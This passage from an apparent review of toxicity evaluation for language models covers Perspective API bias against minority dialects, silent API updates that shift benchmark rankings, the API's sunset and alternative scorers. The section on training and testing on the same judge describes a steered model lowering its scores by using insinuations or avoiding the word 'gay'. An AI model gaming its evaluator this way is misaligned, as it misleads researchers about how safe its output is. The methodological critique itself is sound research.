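A method that relies on a biased scorer can lower toxicity scores by making a model avoid certain groups. Welbl and colleagues tested this by measuring *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, on existing texts. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Training on filtered text raised the loss more for sentences about women than for those about men, and more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans. The increase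 was largest for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted those sentences best.

Tweets in African American English were already harder for the unfiltered model to predict, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Filtering also reduced the model's general ability. On ordinary web text, the strictly filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size.

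Stronger steering can make this bias much worse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium. On harmless tweets, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mention minorities. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. With GeDi at the highest steering strength they tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

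Xu and colleagues expect steering with prompts to have the same bias, though they didn't test it. The bias seems likely with soft prompts trained on Jigsaw's comments or Perspective scores. A prompt made of example conversations isn't trained on such labels, but the base model may have picked up similar associations from the web.

Average perplexity can hide even severe harm of this kind. Suppose an output filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that it can raise the loss per token by at most

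−(1/n) ln ε,

where n is the length of the text in tokens. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and n = 500, the limit is 0.037, which means a rise in perplexity of less than 4%. Such a filter could block almost every text about one religion and still look harmless by this measure.

### A scorer that changes over time

Jigsaw retrains the API without always announcing it, and users can't choose an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023 to measure the effect. The number with toxic scores had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. They call this a 49% drop, but it is 46% by these counts.

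Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for an opening about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The benchmark's standard "toxic" group therefore contains thousands of openings that the newer API scores as non-toxic. Another 232 openings changed from non-toxic to toxic, including some with slurs that the older version had missed.

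The updates also affected rankings. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had tested 37 models over about six months, and each score came from the version of the API in use at the time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text in April 2023, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

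Pozzobon and colleagues found the same problem in research on detoxification. UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model during generation, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but the same text scored 0.236 a few months later, 29% lower. The UDDIA paper had compared its result with older scores for other methods. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than in the published comparison, and DAPT looked less toxic.

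A new method can therefore seem better just because researchers tested it later. DetoxiGen's expected maximum toxicity of 0.254 in 2024 is 19% below the 0.314 that Liu and colleagues published for DExperts in 2021. Rescoring alone changed UDDIA's score by more than that gap. The same concern applies to TOLE, because Li and colleagues measured its reduction from an older figure for GPT-2 Large.

Published figures for unsteered GPT-2 Large show how unstable this starting point is.

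| Source | Year | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2021 | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | 2024 | 0.557 | 0.567 |
| Niu and colleagues | 2024 | 0.499 | 0.400 |
| *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* | 2025 | 0.385 | 0.254 |

Changes in the API can't explain all of this, since the highest figures are from 2024. Differences in the openings and in how the programs sampled text probably contribute too.

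Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text and the date of scoring, and rescoring older text before comparing it with new results. Trends within one paper are less exposed to this problem if the researchers scored all the models at about the same time, so the trends with model size in the NVIDIA, Llama-2 and T5 experiments are safer than rankings of methods from different years.

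### The end of the Perspective API

Researchers won't be able to rescore text with the Perspective API after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the API's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used the API to evaluate language models. To preserve some basis for comparison, they have released the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. But researchers can't use these scores to determine how the API would have rated text from a new model.

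Evaluators have several replacements, each with drawbacks:

- *Detoxify* is an open classifier, so researchers can keep using the same version. But it learned from Jigsaw's comments and therefore shares the API's notion of toxicity and some of its biases.
- *OpenAI's moderation service* is free but, like the Perspective API, it can change without notice.
- *Guard models* such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the evaluator describe in a prompt what counts as harmful. Two evaluators with different prompts then measure different things.
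- *General language models* can rate toxicity on request. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) uses a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that rates posts from 1 to 5. A small GPT-4.1 model performed better but cost almost ten times as much.

The choice of scorer matters a great deal. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compares several scorers on posts by fans of otome games, a type of romance video game. The table shows what share of the toxic posts each scorer found, and what share of the posts it flagged were toxic.

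| Scorer | Toxic posts found | Flagged posts that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58% | 37% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 12% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 84% |

DeepSeek-V3 did much better than the Perspective API, but the smallest language model did worse, and GPT-4o missed more toxic posts than GPT-4o mini. The comparison used fan posts, which differ from continuations of web text, so the ranking may not hold for such continuations.

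The rating scale can also limit what a test detects. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, with only three reference points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The four models it tested all averaged between 0.050 and 0.085. A scale this coarse may not separate a slightly rude answer from a polite one, so it would measure small effects of steering poorly.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. They also want researchers who use language models as judges to publish the judge's instructions and settings.

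### Training and testing on the same judge

A better scorer would still give misleading results if a method had learned to exploit it. For example, a soft prompt trained to get low Perspective scores can make the model stop insulting people, replace open insults with insinuations that the API misses, or avoid the word "gay". All three lower the score, but only the first makes the text less toxic.

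The table sorts the methods by how closely their training signal resembles the API, with the closest first.

| Source of the signal | Methods |
|---|---|
| Perspective scores | Quark, TIDE, DAPT, SGEAT, the method of Cao and colleagues, the patches of Arif and colleagues |
| Labelled online comments, mostly from Jigsaw | DExperts, DetoxiGen, contrastive prefixes, DisCup, TOLE, the soft prompts of Ajwani and colleagues |
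| Polite rewrites by people | T5 prefixes of He and colleagues |
| No toxicity labels or scores | Example conversations, written instructions, the contexts of Wingate and colleagues, self-debiasing |

Methods in the second row can't learn the API's individual quirks, but they can learn biases that the API learned from similar comments. Methods in the last row have no toxicity scorer to exploit during training. But a researcher who tries eleven instructions and keeps the one with the lowest score still fits the prompt to the scorer, though much less strongly than thousands of training steps would.

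Testing a method on other prompts with the same scorer doesn't settle whether the scorer misses some toxic text. TOLE's good results on creative-writing prompts are evidence that it works on more than web text, but not that the scorer catches all toxic text.

Human ratings are better evidence. Students rated TOLE's output as less toxic than that of a plain soft prompt, and human raters confirmed that self-debiasing works. The ratings support SGEAT less strongly. In the smallest NVIDIA model, it lowered toxicity probability by 27 points but the share of "toxic" human judgements by only 10. The two measures aren't identical, but the difference suggests that the API may overstate the benefit of a method trained on text that the API selected.

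Using a second classifier is cheaper. Saglam and Kalogerias checked TIDE with Detoxify, which also found low toxicity, but Detoxify and the API share training data, so the test is only partly independent. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) scores models trained by reinforcement learning with four classifiers, including the one that supplied the reward. With one of the paper's training targets, its methods produced much less toxic text than standard PPO according to all four. The size of the advantage varied by classifier. For one method, it was about fourfold under the main classifier and about tenfold under two others.

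### Comparing model sizes across papers

The experiments on model size would not be directly comparable even with a perfect toxicity scorer, because they also differ in perplexity, openings and steering strength.

Papers compute perplexity with different reference models and sampling settings, and their values for unsteered GPT-2 Large range from 4.13 to 27.3. Raw increases can mislead even within one paper. In Niu and colleagues' tests, unsteered perplexity was 49.9 for GPT-2 small and 18.2 for GPT-2 XL, so a rise of 5 would be a 10% increase for small but 27% for XL. Comparing percentage increases is fairer, with perplexity computed by a single model from outside the series of sizes being tested.

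The share of toxic openings in a test can affect the toxicity score as much as the choice of model does. The largest Gopher model has a toxicity probability of 0.38 on non-toxic openings and 0.89 on toxic ones. A sample with 22% toxic openings, as in the full benchmark, would give about 0.49, while an evenly split sample would give about 0.64. Askell and colleagues found that their prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models on toxic openings, and a test with only non-toxic openings could have missed this trend.

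Steering strength is the hardest of the three to make comparable. Wingate and colleagues used the same ω for every model, and Niu and colleagues used the same α, but the same value can have a weaker effect in a larger model. Saglam and Kalogerias tuned TIDE separately for each model, which can also distort the comparison if the tuning favours low toxicity in one model and fluency in another.

An example with invented numbers shows how a fixed strength can reverse the result.

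| Model and strength | Reduction in toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, ω = 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Large model, ω = 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Large model, ω = 4 | 42% | 10% |

At ω = 2, the large model seems harder to steer. When both models lose the same amount of fluency, it responds slightly better.

Niu and colleagues' results for Llama-2 are less exposed to this problem, because perplexity rose by about the same percentage in all three models.
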